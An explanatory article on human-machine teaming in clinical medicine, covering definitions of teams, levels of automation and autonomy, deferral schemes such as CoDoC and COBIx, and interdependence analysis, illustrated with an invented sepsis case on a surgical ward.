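# Human-machine teaming in high-stakes medicine

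## What human-machine teaming means in medicine

In human-machine teaming, people and machines with different abilities work towards a shared goal and depend on each other's contributions. In medicine, doctors, nurses and other clinicians work with computer systems that analyse a patient's data or act on it, and the shared goal is that patient's care. Such systems already flag deteriorating patients, recommend drug doses, interpret scans and offer alternative diagnoses during care, according to *The next frontier in healthcare simulation is human-AI teaming*, a 2026 paper on preparing clinical teams for them.

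Researchers also use the terms "human-AI teaming" and "human-autonomy teaming". Chen, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming*, associate "human-autonomy teaming" with more independent machines, but the terms overlap so heavily that they can be treated as one subject with little loss. The origin of the research matters more than the label, because the US military has sponsored much of it. Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, a review written partly by researchers at the Air Force's research laboratory, advise caution in applying its lessons outside military settings. One difference between a hospital ward and a cockpit is that the person whose life is at risk on a ward is a patient with a say in what happens.

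In an invented case, Mr. Doyle, 68, is on a surgical ward two days after a bowel operation. Software finds a fast heart rate, fast breathing and a mild fever in his electronic record and alerts his nurse to possible sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The nurse, already at his bedside, knows that his pain relief ran out an hour ago and that he has just struggled back from the bathroom. Nobody has entered either fact in the record. Pain and effort can raise his heart and breathing rates, but they don't explain the fever, and infection is a real danger after bowel surgery. What the nurse knows therefore makes sepsis less likely but doesn't rule it out.

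### Defining the team

The main definitions of human-machine teaming all require a common goal and interdependence, but differ in how much else they require. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a US National Academies committee report written for the military, gives the loosest definition: at least one person and at least one AI system that have to collaborate and coordinate to finish a task. *AI Enabling Technologies* (Gadepally, Goodwin and colleagues, 2019), a survey from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, defines teaming by interdependence alone. It uses "collaboration" for a wider category that also includes work done in sequence or only loosely coordinated.

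Lyons and colleagues ask for far more. On their account a team needs five things:

- The machine has agency, meaning the ability and the authority to act.
- It communicates.
- Its communication lets the human understand what it intends to do.
- Human and machine share a mental model, a working picture of the task, the team's strengths and weaknesses, and who does what.
- Each depends on the other.

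The definitions classify Mr. Doyle's alert differently. It meets the National Academies' definition because the ward needs both the software and the nurse to catch sepsis early. It may not meet the Lincoln Laboratory definition. If the nurse simply checks the patient after the alert fires, she and the software are working in sequence, not interdependently. But if she relies on alerts to decide which of eight patients to see first, and the software relies on the readings she enters, they are interdependent. The alert fails the five-part test because the software can only send a message and cannot take in her reply.

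This looseness affects how far anyone can trust research on "human-AI teams" in general. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, sorted 53 experimental papers using categories from the psychology of human teams and found that the term covered five distinct kinds of team. In one experiment, a person and a face-recognition system controlled entry to a building; in another, two people and an AI took aerial reconnaissance photographs. Hughes and Habli doubt that findings transfer from one kind to another, and they note that existing definitions offer no practical way to tell a teammate from a tool. Their categories also count sequential work as a form of interdependence, whereas the Lincoln Laboratory survey leaves sequential work out. Anyone applying such results to a hospital first has to check what the people and the AI each did in the experiment.

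### What each side brings

In the usual account, people contribute judgment and have the authority to decide, while machines contribute speed and processing capacity. The National Academies committee described roughly this division, with machines providing computational speed and large memory, and people handling key decisions and adaptive planning. *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, a 2026 review, still divides the strengths similarly, crediting humans with creativity, judgment and social intelligence, and AI with pattern recognition and tireless performance.

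Parts of this account are out of date, especially the claim about judgment. In 2022 the National Academies committee described AI as brittle, lacking a model of cause and effect, and inadequate for working alone in many complex or novel situations for the foreseeable future. By February 2026, *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* (Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues, 2026) was describing systems that hold conversations and adjust their suggestions to what people do. It also reports that developers can design large language models (AI systems trained on text) to detect conflicts between goals, generate alternative options and argue the opposing case, all of which are parts of judgment and planning. The paper also lists human weaknesses that the usual account tends to omit, including fatigue, overconfidence and susceptibility to pressure.

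The account of what machines do well needs revising too. Older software at least gave the same output for the same input. Generative systems are designed to produce randomised outputs, and language models can present false or outdated information in confident language. A system's large memory is less useful to a nurse if she has to check its output.

Two human contributions hold up better, and neither depends much on who reasons best. The first is access to context. Russell and Kumar (2022), in *Providing Care*, a paper on machine teammates in hospitals, observe that AI often lacks qualitative context, and Mr. Doyle's case shows how ordinary that context can be. The nurse knows about the pain because she was in the room. The software could have used that information if somebody had charted it, so this advantage shrinks as records improve. The second contribution is authority. Gonzalez and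 colleagues hold that people must keep the final say over consequential decisions because an AI system cannot bear responsibility for harm. Greater machine accuracy does not refute this argument, because it is about accountability. The National Academies committee adds the practical reason that people perform better when they stay engaged in the work. Unlike the ethical reason, this one depends on evidence about performance.

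### Automation and three kinds of autonomy

Automation is a fixed, pre-programmed function within a narrow task, while autonomy involves some freedom to choose actions, including in situations the designers did not foresee. Lyons and colleagues illustrate the difference with a pilot who uses an autopilot without hesitation, as part of the aircraft's controls, but would balk at flying a dangerous mission with an autonomous drone in place of a trusted human wingman. The pilot can easily verify what the autopilot does. The drone would have to respond to threats that nobody listed in advance, and the pilot would have to trust it to help when needed.

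The distinction between automation and autonomy is less clear than the pilot example suggests. The National Academies committee treats autonomy as independence, to be specified by asking "autonomy from whom, and autonomy to do what". Its example of high autonomy is space hardware that puts itself into "safe mode" when it detects certain conditions. By the pilot example's standard, this is automation, because engineers fixed the response beforehand. That standard is based on how flexible a system is, while the committee's is based on how free it is from supervision.

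Machine autonomy, in the sense most useful for medicine, is the extent to which a system may choose and carry out an action without a person's approval. It usually matters more to patients than how sophisticated the system's analysis is. The software behind Mr. Doyle's alert might use three simple thresholds or an elaborate model trained on many thousands of records, but its autonomy is low as long as it may only notify a nurse. If the hospital lets it decide when to order blood tests and place the order itself, its autonomy rises, even though its analysis is no better.

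Medicine already used the word "autonomy" in two other ways. Clinician autonomy is a doctor's or nurse's freedom to judge and act on their own professional reasoning. Patient autonomy is the patient's right to decide about their own care. All three kinds of autonomy, including the machine's, can matter in a single case. The software might order a test, the nurse might decide that pain explains the readings and hold off calling a doctor, and Mr. Doyle might refuse antibiotics regardless of the software's output or the nurse's judgment. A change in one kind of autonomy need not change another. A rule that obliges the nurse to escalate every alert reduces her autonomy without increasing the machine's, because the software still only sends messages. Mr. Doyle's right to overrule the nurse is also separate from her freedom to overrule the software.

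### High stakes and the loop

In engineering, Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, apply "high-stakes" to systems where errors have severe consequences, where uncertainty is high or time is short, and where oversight has little chance of reversing a mistake. Much hospital computing does not meet this definition. Russell and Kumar count billing, documentation and resource-management software among a hospital's machine teammates, but staff usually have time to correct a billing error. Mr. Doyle's alert is high-stakes because sepsis can kill, his signs have more than one explanation, and a doctor can stop an unnecessary antibiotic but cannot recover the hours lost by starting a necessary one late.

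Three common terms describe how closely a person takes part in such decisions. A human "in the loop" approves each action, as when the software proposes antibiotics and a doctor signs the order. A human "on the loop" supervises and can intervene, as when the software orders blood tests itself and a nurse can cancel them. When humans are "out of the loop", nobody takes part in the individual case. Engineers divide this range more finely into levels of automation.

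Gadepally and colleagues suggest choosing among these positions by weighing the consequence of an error against confidence in the machine. In their scheme, people make the decisions that gravely affect lives, and the machine can make low-consequence decisions that it handles reliably. The scheme is sensible but incomplete for medicine, because a decision can be serious enough to call for human approval but too urgent to wait for it. The National Academies committee accepts that time limits may sometimes force an AI system to act by itself, and gives cybersecurity as its example.

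Sources also use the "loop" terms differently. The National Academies glossary uses "on-the-loop" control for systems so fast or so busy that nobody expects a person to step in before an error occurs, and people can only switch the system off or change its behaviour. It uses "out-of-the-loop" for the tendency of people who work with automation to notice its faults late. *Artificial intelligence research in radiation oncology*, a 2024 guide for cancer specialists, uses "physician-in-the-loop" for clinicians who help to develop a model, for instance by checking its training data, rather than for those who approve a patient's treatment. A hospital's assurance that it keeps a clinician in the loop therefore means little unless it specifies which process the clinician takes part in.

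A person can approve an AI system's actions without having control over the system. The National Academies committee reports a NATO working group's conclusion that meaningful control requires freedom to choose, the ability to affect the system's behaviour, time to do so, enough understanding of the situation, and the ability to predict what the system will do. A nurse who has a few seconds between patients to accept or dismiss an alert is formally in the loop but may lack most of these.

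### Teammate or tool

Some researchers think it is a mistake to call people and machines a team. The best-known critic, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, argues that calling a system a "teammate" promises more than designers can deliver and will mislead users. He prefers words such as "supertool" that make it plain whose goals the system serves. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of the debate, links his position to responsibility, on the grounds that talk of teammates suggests distributed agency and leaves it unclear who answers for an error, while talk of tools keeps a person visibly in charge. Evans, Robbins and Bryson (2023), in *Do We Collaborate With What We Design?*, object instead that collaboration assumes parties of similar status, and that respect for human dignity may require a sharp distinction between real and fake peers.

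The National Academies committee conceded that Shneiderman's arguments have merit but kept the word because it considers team membership a matter of having an interdependent role in the work. A soldier depends on a rifle, a helmet and a map, but they are not team members because they have no such role. A search dog does have one, though nobody considers it a colleague of equal rank. On this view, belonging to a team does not imply equal ability, responsibility or authority. In their essay, Richter and Schwabe (2025) also accept AI as a team member while granting that it lacks human-like shared understanding.

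Both camps want a human in charge, but they disagree about how the word "team" affects the people who hear it. The committee's argument is stronger when applied to designers, because thinking of the nurse and the alert as a team prompts them to ask what she needs to know about the software and what information it would need from her. The word "tool" prompts those questions less readily. Shneiderman's worry applies more to staff on the ward. Lyons and colleagues cite a survey in which about a third of respondents regarded the intelligent technology they worked with as a teammate, but that figure does not show that the belief misled them.

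Calling the alert a tool or a teammate can affect who is held responsible, so the wrong word could do harm. If the alert is a tool, the nurse who used it, the hospital that bought it or the company that made it answers for what follows. The nurse may then have to answer for an output she had no means of checking. If the alert is a teammate, it seems natural to assign it some of the blame, but a machine cannot be held to account. Cañas (2022), in *AI and Ethics When Human Beings Collaborate With AI Agents*, proposes the stricter condition that collaborators share responsibility only when each supervises the other. The nurse can check the alert, but the software does not monitor her, so by this standard they do not share responsibility, even if the hospital calls them teammates.

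Experiments suggest that in practice people shift blame toward the human. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, ran four studies with 1,801 people. Participants considered a two-member bank lending team that had made an error, in most versions a serious one such as discriminating against applicants, and nothing in the story showed which member was at fault. On a 100-point scale, they assigned the human 7 to 14 points more responsibility when the other member was an AI than when it was a second person. They did this even when they imagined being that human. The effect arose because participants saw the AI as less autonomous and so held it less responsible. Lyons and colleagues report a compatible pattern from earlier work, in which people blamed robots less than human operators for an error, but blamed robots more as their autonomy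 increased.

The experiments used imagined bank errors rather than clinical ones. They also compared an AI partner with a human partner, so they cannot show whether calling the AI a tool would have made a difference. But they are evidence against the common expectation that people will blame the machine when a human-machine team fails. If Mr. Doyle turns out to have sepsis and was treated late, the nurse who attributed his readings to pain can expect more of the blame than if a colleague, rather than a computer, had raised the alarm.

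## How tasks and authority are divided between clinician and machine

A nurse can fairly be held responsible for a decision only if she was free to make it, so a hospital that installs sepsis software must decide what the software may do by itself. Engineers have had scales for this since 1978, when Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published a list of ten levels of automation in a report on undersea vehicles. At level 1 the person does everything. At level 2 the computer offers a full set of options, at level 3 a shortlist, and at level 4 a single recommendation. At level 5 it carries out the recommendation if the person approves, and at level 6 it does so unless the person vetoes it within a set time. From level 7 up it acts without asking, and the levels differ mainly in how much the person learns afterwards.

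Levels 5 and 6 are adjacent on the list but could lead to opposite results for Mr. Doyle. Suppose the software proposes an antibiotic while the only doctor on duty is in the operating theatre. At level 5, he doesn't get the drug because the order is waiting for a signature. At level 6, the order goes through when the time runs out, and he gets the drug whether or not he needs it.

### Four functions, each with its own level

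A single number on the scale describes many systems poorly. Mr. Doyle's alert would rank high because it analyses his readings without help, but low because it can't act on what it finds. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) addresses this by giving a separate level to each of four functions, which are acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and acting on it.

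CIEHF's *Human Factors and Ergonomics in Healthcare AI*, a white paper from the UK's professional body for ergonomists, applies the four functions to an ambulance call centre. Call handlers there have to recognise cardiac arrests from callers' descriptions, and they miss a significant number.

| Function | Call handler alone | Handler with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Asks about symptoms | Handler asks; AI listens and records | Chatbot asks about symptoms |
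| Analysing it | Ranks the symptoms | AI flags a possible cardiac arrest; handler ranks the symptoms | AI ranks the symptoms |
| Selecting a decision | Chooses a priority | AI suggests a priority; handler accepts or rejects it | AI chooses a priority |
| Acting | Records the priority for the dispatcher | AI records the priority; handler authorises sending it | AI dispatches the ambulance |

Designers can mix the columns, for instance by fully automating the analysis and leaving the choice of priority to the handler. The white paper describes the last step of the shared arrangement in two ways. In its diagram, the handler authorises the message to the dispatcher, but in its text, the AI may dispatch the ambulance by itself. An ambulance service buying such a system would need to know which version it was getting.

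The level of automation can also change during a shift. The National Academies committee distinguishes adaptive automation, in which the system sets the level, from adaptable automation, in which the person does. The few studies that compare the two generally favour adaptable automation on workload, performance and preference. But a nurse may be too busy to change the setting when she most needs help.

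Autonomy scales written for medicine often add a column for responsibility. *Levels of Autonomy and Safety Assurance for AI-based Clinical Decision Systems* (Festor, Habli and colleagues, 2021) describes software that doses drugs for sepsis. At level 1, clinicians see a recommended dose. At level 2, the software changes the dose while a doctor continually checks it. At level 3, nobody watches continuously, and the software requests human help when its output is uncertain, so it must be able to detect when that output may be wrong. Level 4 has no human backup, and Festor and colleagues doubt that it would ever be desirable in healthcare.

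In their table, both the final decision and responsibility for it pass from the human to the AI at level 3. Software cannot bear responsibility, so in practice it would fall to another person or organisation, such as the hospital or the manufacturer.

### What intensive-care staff would hand over

Bienefeld, Keller and Grote (2024), in *Human-AI Teaming in Critical Care*, asked people who build medical AI and people who would use it how they would divide the work of an intensive care unit between clinicians and AI. They first identified six core tasks, drawing on observations of 30 morning shifts. Then 19 data scientists took part in a Delphi survey, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and answer again until enough of them agree. This survey required 70% agreement and took three rounds. The researchers also interviewed 25 physicians and 36 nurses.

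The survey offered four levels:

- Level 1: AI cannot significantly improve on human performance.
- Level 2: AI helps, but the task always needs a person.
- Level 3: AI could do the task alone, but human input makes it more reliable.
- Level 4: AI does the task without human input, and people step in as troubleshooters.

The percentages below come from the data scientists. The clinicians gave interviews instead, and Bienefeld and colleagues judged the two groups' views very similar on most tasks.

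| Task | Level chosen | Agreement on the level | Share saying AI should be used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring patient data | 4 | 73% | 92% |
| Documenting clinical information | 3 | 90% | 100% |
| Analysing medical data | 3 | 100% | 92% |
| Prescribing medication or treatment | 2 | 90% | 92% |
| Diagnosis | 2 | 90% | 53% |
| Interacting with patients | 1 | 90% | 0% |

The agreement figures may be based on fewer people than the study design suggests. The paper counts one expert as 9.1% and two as 18.2%, which is correct for a panel of 11, but it also reports that none of the 19 experts dropped out. If only 11 answered, eight people made up the consensus on monitoring.

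Clinicians would accept full automation of monitoring only if it were reliable enough to leave alone. One nurse explained that existing systems still need watching, so they double the effort and leave less time for the patient. A junior doctor welcomed warnings about drug interactions but thought it too dangerous for a system to start a therapy directly.

Nearly all the data scientists thought AI could help with diagnosis, but 47% thought it shouldn't be used for it. Some cited bias and lack of transparency. Others thought that diagnosis was the core of being a doctor and that AI would take away the reason people enter the profession. The clinicians didn't share that worry. All of them supported using AI in diagnosis as long as they kept the final decision, and none mentioned a loss of status. They were more concerned that care would become standardised. One nurse pointed out that a blood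 pressure of 60 leaves one patient feeling fine and another flat on the floor.

Both groups rejected AI for interacting with patients, for two reasons. One was that machines can't show empathy convincingly. This reason now looks weak, since the paper itself cites a panel of physicians who rated ChatGPT's replies to patients as more empathetic than doctors' replies. The other was that care between humans matters in itself, an objection that no improvement in the software would resolve. But no patients took part in the study, and they may disagree.

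The paper ends with a decision chart recommending that if a system is nearly perfect but clinicians cannot interpret or control it, the hospital should consider automating the task fully rather than adding more human checks. The reasoning is that a clinician who can't evaluate the output adds little safety but is still accountable for it. The recommendation applies only if the system is nearly perfect on the hospital's own patients. The CIEHF white paper cites an independent test of a widely used sepsis model that found it significantly less accurate than its internal validation had suggested.

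More recent interviews suggest that caution persists even about paperwork. In *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (2026), a participant warned that having AI write patient histories straight into permanent records would, if done enough times, lead to terrible mistakes. Another said, "we don't like autonomy here." The physicians and nurses in *Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work* were more open to delegation. They expected to move from consulting a tool to handing over parts of a workflow, with the system coordinating several steps in a row. One nurse thought this would relieve her of much organisational work, but she would still want to know what the system had done.

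### The five-level gradient of clinical autonomy

Software that carries out several steps in a row can do very different things under one product name. Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, therefore assign a level to each action within a particular workflow rather than to the product. Their scale, published in November 2026, runs from A0 to A4. Applied to Mr. Doyle, it might look like this:

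- **A0, informational support:** the software charts his temperature and heart rate since the operation.
- **A1, advisory decision support:** it warns of possible sepsis and recommends antibiotics.
- **A2, human-confirmed execution:** it fills in the antibiotic order, and a doctor has to authorise the order before it reaches the pharmacy.
- **A3, bounded delegated action:** it orders blood tests itself whenever his readings meet criteria that the hospital set in advance.
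- **A4, adaptive autonomous management:** over several days it orders tests, adjusts his treatment and revises its plan as results arrive.

The same software could be at A1 for antibiotics and A3 for blood tests.

Liu and Liu draw two boundaries on this scale. One, the action-enablement boundary, lies between A1 and A2, where the software begins to prepare actions that the hospital's systems can execute. At A1 a doctor who agrees with the advice still has to choose a drug, work out a dose and write the order. At A2 she can do all of that with one click, so a careless click can put a wrong dose into Mr. Doyle's drip. Liu and Liu therefore require explicit, informed authorisation for each case before the system releases the order. A doctor who clears twenty prepared orders at the end of a shift has authorised them explicitly, but she probably was not informed about each one.

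The delegation boundary lies between A2 and A3. Beyond it, the software acts without anyone authorising the action for that patient at that time. People chose the criteria and can suspend the system, but nobody considers Mr. Doyle before his blood test goes ahead. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* uses different levels but places its critical transition at the same point, where the software goes from advising to carrying out delegated tasks.

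How much authority a machine should have over an action depends largely on the consequences of getting it wrong. *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology* recommends sorting an agent's actions in advance into those it may take automatically, those that need a clinician's confirmation and those it must escalate. Monitoring laboratory values and spotting missing tests are in the automatic group. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review of newer systems, adds that human oversight is most useful before a serious or hard-to-reverse action, and less useful as a nominal review at the end.

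*Governing Embodied AI in Clinical Care* (Liu and Liu, 2026) sets formal conditions for machines that move or touch patients. Even a competent machine may act only if staff can detect a failure, interrupt it, and reverse or treat its effects, and if the possible harm has a limit. A robot that turns patients in bed might do so correctly almost every time and still not meet these conditions if nobody could stop it mid-turn.

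The gradient does not require hospitals to move to higher levels. Liu and Liu accept that A1 or A2 may remain the right level, and the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* makes the more general point that developers can choose how much autonomy to give a system of any given ability. The gradient is a proposal and still needs independent testing. It would be of limited use if two hospitals assigned the same software different levels.

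### Letting a score decide who reads the scan

Work can also be divided by patient, with the machine handling some cases alone and a clinician handling the others. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025), a review of experiments, credits Madras and colleagues with "learning to defer", in which a model either keeps a case or passes it to a human partner, based partly on that partner's strengths and weaknesses.

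*Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* (Dvijotham and Cemgil, 2023) describes CoDoC, a medical tool built by Google researchers. It works alongside an existing AI system that gives each scan a score from 0 (certainly no disease) to 1 (certainly disease). In its simplest form, CoDoC is a rule with two thresholds. The hospital accepts the AI's finding of no disease if the score is below the lower threshold, and its finding of disease if the score is above the upper one. A clinician reads the scans that score in between.

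CoDoC learns the thresholds from past cases, often only a few hundred. For each case it needs the AI's score, the clinician's reading and the true diagnosis, for instance from a biopsy. It estimates whether the clinician or the AI does better on scans with a given score, and defers to the clinician at scores where the clinician does better. This comparison uses a weight, chosen in advance, that trades sensitivity (the share of diseased patients the team catches) against specificity (the share of healthy patients it correctly clears). Since few of the past cases involve disease, many pairs of thresholds can fit them equally well. In *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022) solved this by smoothing the estimates across neighbouring scores, which gives a single deferral region.

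On mammograms from 25,856 women in England, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives than the usual procedure, in which two readers examine each scan and a third may settle disagreements. It detected as many cancers and cut the clinicians' reading by 66%. It did less well on chest X-rays for tuberculosis, where it reduced false positives for three of five commercial AI systems. For the other two, no deferral rule based on their scores could have helped significantly. All of these results came from old records in which the clinicians' readings were already fixed, so they can't show how radiologists would read if they stopped receiving the easy scans.

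In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 X-rays are abnormal. Clinicians with a sensitivity of 90% who read them all can expect to miss 10. If the machine first clears the 400 lowest-scoring X-rays, including one abnormal one, the clinicians read the other 600. They can expect to miss 10% of the 99 abnormal X-rays that remain, or 9.9. Adding the one the machine cleared gives 10.9 expected misses.

The machine was right about 399 of 400 films, but the team still misses slightly more disease than before, because clinicians never see the one abnormal film, which they would have had a 90% chance of catching. To break even, their sensitivity *s* on the other films has to rise from 90% to about 90.9%, the solution to 1 + 99 × (1 − *s*) = 10. That seems achievable for people with 40% fewer films to read, but a hospital would have to measure whether it happens.

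The example also makes two simplifications that count against the machine. First, an abnormal film with a very low score is probably subtle, and clinicians might well have missed it too. If they had only an even chance of catching it, expected misses would rise to 10.5 rather than 10.9. Second, the example ignores false alarms. If clinicians wrongly flag 5% of normal films, clearing 399 of them spares about 20 healthy people a follow-up. Whether that is worth an extra half or whole missed abnormality depends on the disease, and CoDoC's weight puts a number on the same trade-off.

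### Delegated autonomy

Jia, Evans and colleagues (2025), in *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare*, object that CoDoC relies on the AI's confidence alone. Under its rule, a high enough score for cancer would be accepted without a doctor seeing the scan, and they think some decisions are too serious for that, however confident the AI is. They propose three pathways instead: AI only, clinician only, and both together. The hospital chooses a pathway based on the type of task, the patient's clinical context, how critical the decision is, the AI's confidence, and the known weaknesses of both the AI and the clinicians.

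One worked example is COBIx, software that examines biopsies of the large bowel. These biopsies account for 10% of tissue requests to laboratories, and 30–40% of them are normal. A pathologist reviews any slide that is out of focus or outside the software's training without the software. Biopsies from patients with a history of transplantation also go to a pathologist, because these patients can have a rare condition that the software has not been trained to detect. When COBIx is confident that a biopsy is abnormal, the pathologist reviews it with the software's help. When it isn't confident, the pathologist reviews the biopsy and can ask for the software's prediction.

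COBIx reports a biopsy without a pathologist only if it classifies the tissue as normal with high confidence and the doctor who examined the bowel with a camera also saw nothing wrong. In the X-ray example, a similar check against the patient's symptoms might have sent the one abnormal film back to a clinician, which would have returned the expected misses to 10.

The proposal depends on accurate confidence scores. Predictions scored at 0.9 should be correct nine times in ten, but neural networks tend to be overconfident, which is one reason Jia and colleagues want criteria besides the score. They report no results from running the workflow. They also wrote that no device had approval for autonomous use, although IDx-DR, a US system that screens for diabetic eye disease, was already making autonomous decisions.

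The cases delegated to the machine are the ones clinicians finish fastest, so removing 40% of cases saves much less than 40% of their time. Delegation could also harm training, because trainees traditionally start with simple cases. If they rarely see normal tissue, they may lose their sense of what it looks like and how common it is, and begin to diagnose disease that isn't there.

### Whether work comes apart so neatly

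Both the levels and the pathways assume that a designer can give a machine part of a person's work and leave everything else unchanged. Critics cited by the National Academies committee reject this assumption, arguing that the scales treat humans and machines as substitutes for each other and lack a scientific basis. CIEHF discusses an infusion pump that illustrates the problem. The pump adjusts its own settings and takes over a safety check that a second nurse used to make. That check also gave nurses a chance to teach each other and talk about the patient, which the pump does not. The nurses must also now be able to tell whether the pump is working properly.

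Parasuraman and colleagues accepted in 2000 that automation changes what people do rather than just replacing it. They still hoped their model would help designers choose levels of automation by their effects on people, but its record is mixed. In an exchange with David Kaber, one of the main defenders of levels, Jamieson and Skraaning agree with him that such models may not describe how operators behave in complex real systems.

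Kaber and Mica Endsley defend the scales on other grounds. Levels give "semi-autonomous" a precise meaning, they can change over time, and they address a choice that every designer must make. The last reason is the hardest to dismiss, because someone must decide whether the software may order Mr. Doyle's blood test. Studying how he, the nurse and the software depend on one another can inform that decision but cannot replace it.

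Lawmakers already use levels in this way. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes draft legislation that the state published on 24 November 2026. An "assistive" system takes no clinical action until a licensed provider decides. A "directive" system may act before the provider's review, as long as it follows a protocol approved in advance and the review takes place afterwards. An "integrated autonomous" system can make a diagnosis or start a treatment without meaningful review. The draft defines meaningful review as a provider evaluating "the specific output for the specific individual" before it reaches the patient. A doctor who approved the sepsis protocol but never looked at Mr. Doyle's result would not have carried out a meaningful review.

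*Toward Autonomous Clinics*, a review of clinical robots, suggests a way to keep the levels without relying on a single label. It recommends reporting separately what the robot can do, what the AI can recommend, how far the workflow runs without human input, and who sets the goals, approves risky actions and remains accountable. This could show that two systems with the same label differ in what matters most to a ward, such as whether a nurse can stop them.

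## How clinicians and machines depend on each other

Whether a nurse can stop a machine depends partly on its level of automation, but she also has to notice what it is doing, anticipate what it will do next and have a way to change it. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) built a method for designing human-robot teams around these needs in *Coactive Design*. They argue that designers who only divide tasks between the person and the robot leave out the coordination that joint work requires.

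### Capacity, dependence and interdependence

The theory starts with capacity, meaning everything an entity needs to perform an activity competently by itself, including knowledge, skills, abilities and resources. A robot sent to fetch a can of soda has to know where the refrigerator is, find a path to it and pick up the can, and its battery has to last the trip. The robot is independent for that activity in that situation if it meets all these requirements, and dependent otherwise.

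Johnson and colleagues define interdependence as the set of "complementary relationships" that parties rely on to manage their dependencies in joint activity. They give the example of a train, where the cargo car can't move without the engine and the engine can't carry cargo without the car. The two need each other only because somebody wants the cargo moved. Likewise, Mr. Doyle's nurse and the sepsis software need each other only because of the job they share.

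Some dependencies are hard, so the work can't go ahead unless somebody meets them. For example, software with no link to the ordering system needs a doctor to order Mr. Doyle's antibiotics. Others are soft, and meeting them can improve the work. The nurse could find his fever without an alert, but an alert may bring her to him sooner. Soft dependencies include warnings, progress reports and passing remarks such as "It has started to rain." Johnson and colleagues suggest that great teams often differ from good ones in how they handle soft dependencies, but this is an observation they did not measure.

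Johnson and colleagues' definitions don't fit together perfectly, because they say that dependence requires a missing capacity but also that soft interdependence does not come from a lack of capacity. It is easier to think of a soft dependency as an opening for one party to help another. The category still matters on a ward. The software can issue its alert without the information that Mr. Doyle's pain relief ran out, so a designer who provided only for hard dependencies would give the nurse no way to enter it.

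Meeting one dependency often creates another. A blind person who needs help with navigation can get a guide dog, but the dog doesn't know where its owner wants to go, so the owner now has to direct it. Similarly, a hospital installs an alert because nurses can't watch every patient, but the software then depends on nurses to enter readings promptly. The nurses also need a way to silence false alarms. If the hospital gives them a pause button, somebody has to make sure the pause ends.

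### Observability, predictability and directability

Partners can manage these relationships only if each can see, anticipate and influence what the other does. Johnson and colleagues call these requirements observability, predictability and directability, and apply them to both partners.

- **Observability** means that each party makes the relevant parts of its status and knowledge available to the other, which must be able to interpret them. The alert should display the readings that triggered it. In the other direction, the nurse's knowledge about the pain has to reach the software in a form it can use.
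- **Predictability** means that each party acts consistently enough for the other to plan around it. The nurse should know how often the software checks Mr. Doyle, so that she can judge what an hour without an alert is worth. The software needs a time by which it can expect her answer, or it has no basis for calling someone else.
- **Directability** means that each party can influence the other's behaviour. The nurse directs the software when she dismisses or pauses an alert. The software also directs her, because Johnson and colleagues count a warning as a form of direction if its purpose is to change what somebody does.

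Too much information can cause as much trouble as too little, so the designer aims to provide enough for the relationships the team has chosen to support. An alert that listed every measurement in Mr. Doyle's record would be highly observable but of little use to a nurse with seven other patients.

### Interdependence analysis for one patient

Johnson and colleagues use a table to work out what is enough. The designer first breaks the job into subtasks and notes the capacities each one requires, then lists the possible arrangements of the team, with a different party performing the subtask in each. The designer rates the performer as able to do the subtask, able to do it with less than perfect reliability, able to do only part of it, or unable to do it. The designer rates the supporting party separately, by whether its help is required, could make the work more reliable, could make it more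 efficient, or is impossible.

The original tables use colours for these ratings. The version below uses words and applies the method to Mr. Doyle's case, assuming software that can read his electronic record and send messages but can't place orders.

| Subtask | If the software performs it | Staff's help | If staff perform it | Software's help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect possible sepsis | Partly reliable | More reliable | Partly reliable | More reliable |
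| Confirm or rule it out | Can do only part | Required | Partly reliable | More reliable |
| Order antibiotics | Cannot do it | Not applicable | Can do it | More efficient |
| Reassess him after treatment | Can do only part | Required | Partly reliable | More reliable |

Neither the nurse nor the software is fully reliable at detection, which is a reason to let either one raise the alarm without the other. Johnson and colleagues likewise let either the robot or its operator position the robot's hand, because neither could always do it correctly. Confirmation always requires staff, because the software can estimate a probability but somebody has to examine the patient. For the antibiotic order, the software can only save time, for instance by collecting Mr. Doyle's allergies and kidney results in one place.

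The last step is to choose an arrangement for each subtask and derive what each party must be able to see, predict and direct.

| Subtask and arrangement | See | Predict | Direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Detect:** software performs, nurse supports | Nurse sees the readings behind the alert; software receives her note about his pain | Nurse knows how often the software checks him | Alert calls the nurse to the bed; she can pause it |
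| **Confirm:** doctor performs, software supports | Doctor sees the trend since surgery and any missing tests; software receives the doctor's finding | Software has a deadline for the doctor's answer | Software contacts a second doctor if the deadline passes; either doctor can dismiss the alert |
| **Order:** doctor performs, software supports | Doctor sees allergies and kidney results, with dates; software receives the order | Doctor knows that the software never sends an order itself | Software warns of an allergy; doctor can override the warning |
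| **Reassess:** nurse performs, software supports | Nurse sees readings from before and after the first dose; software receives the time of the dose | Both work to the same time for the next check | Software reminds the nurse; she can bring the check forward |

The ratings are the designer's own judgments, and the result is only as good as they are. A hospital that overrates how closely its staff can watch patients at three in the morning will produce a poor design, even though the table looks tidy.

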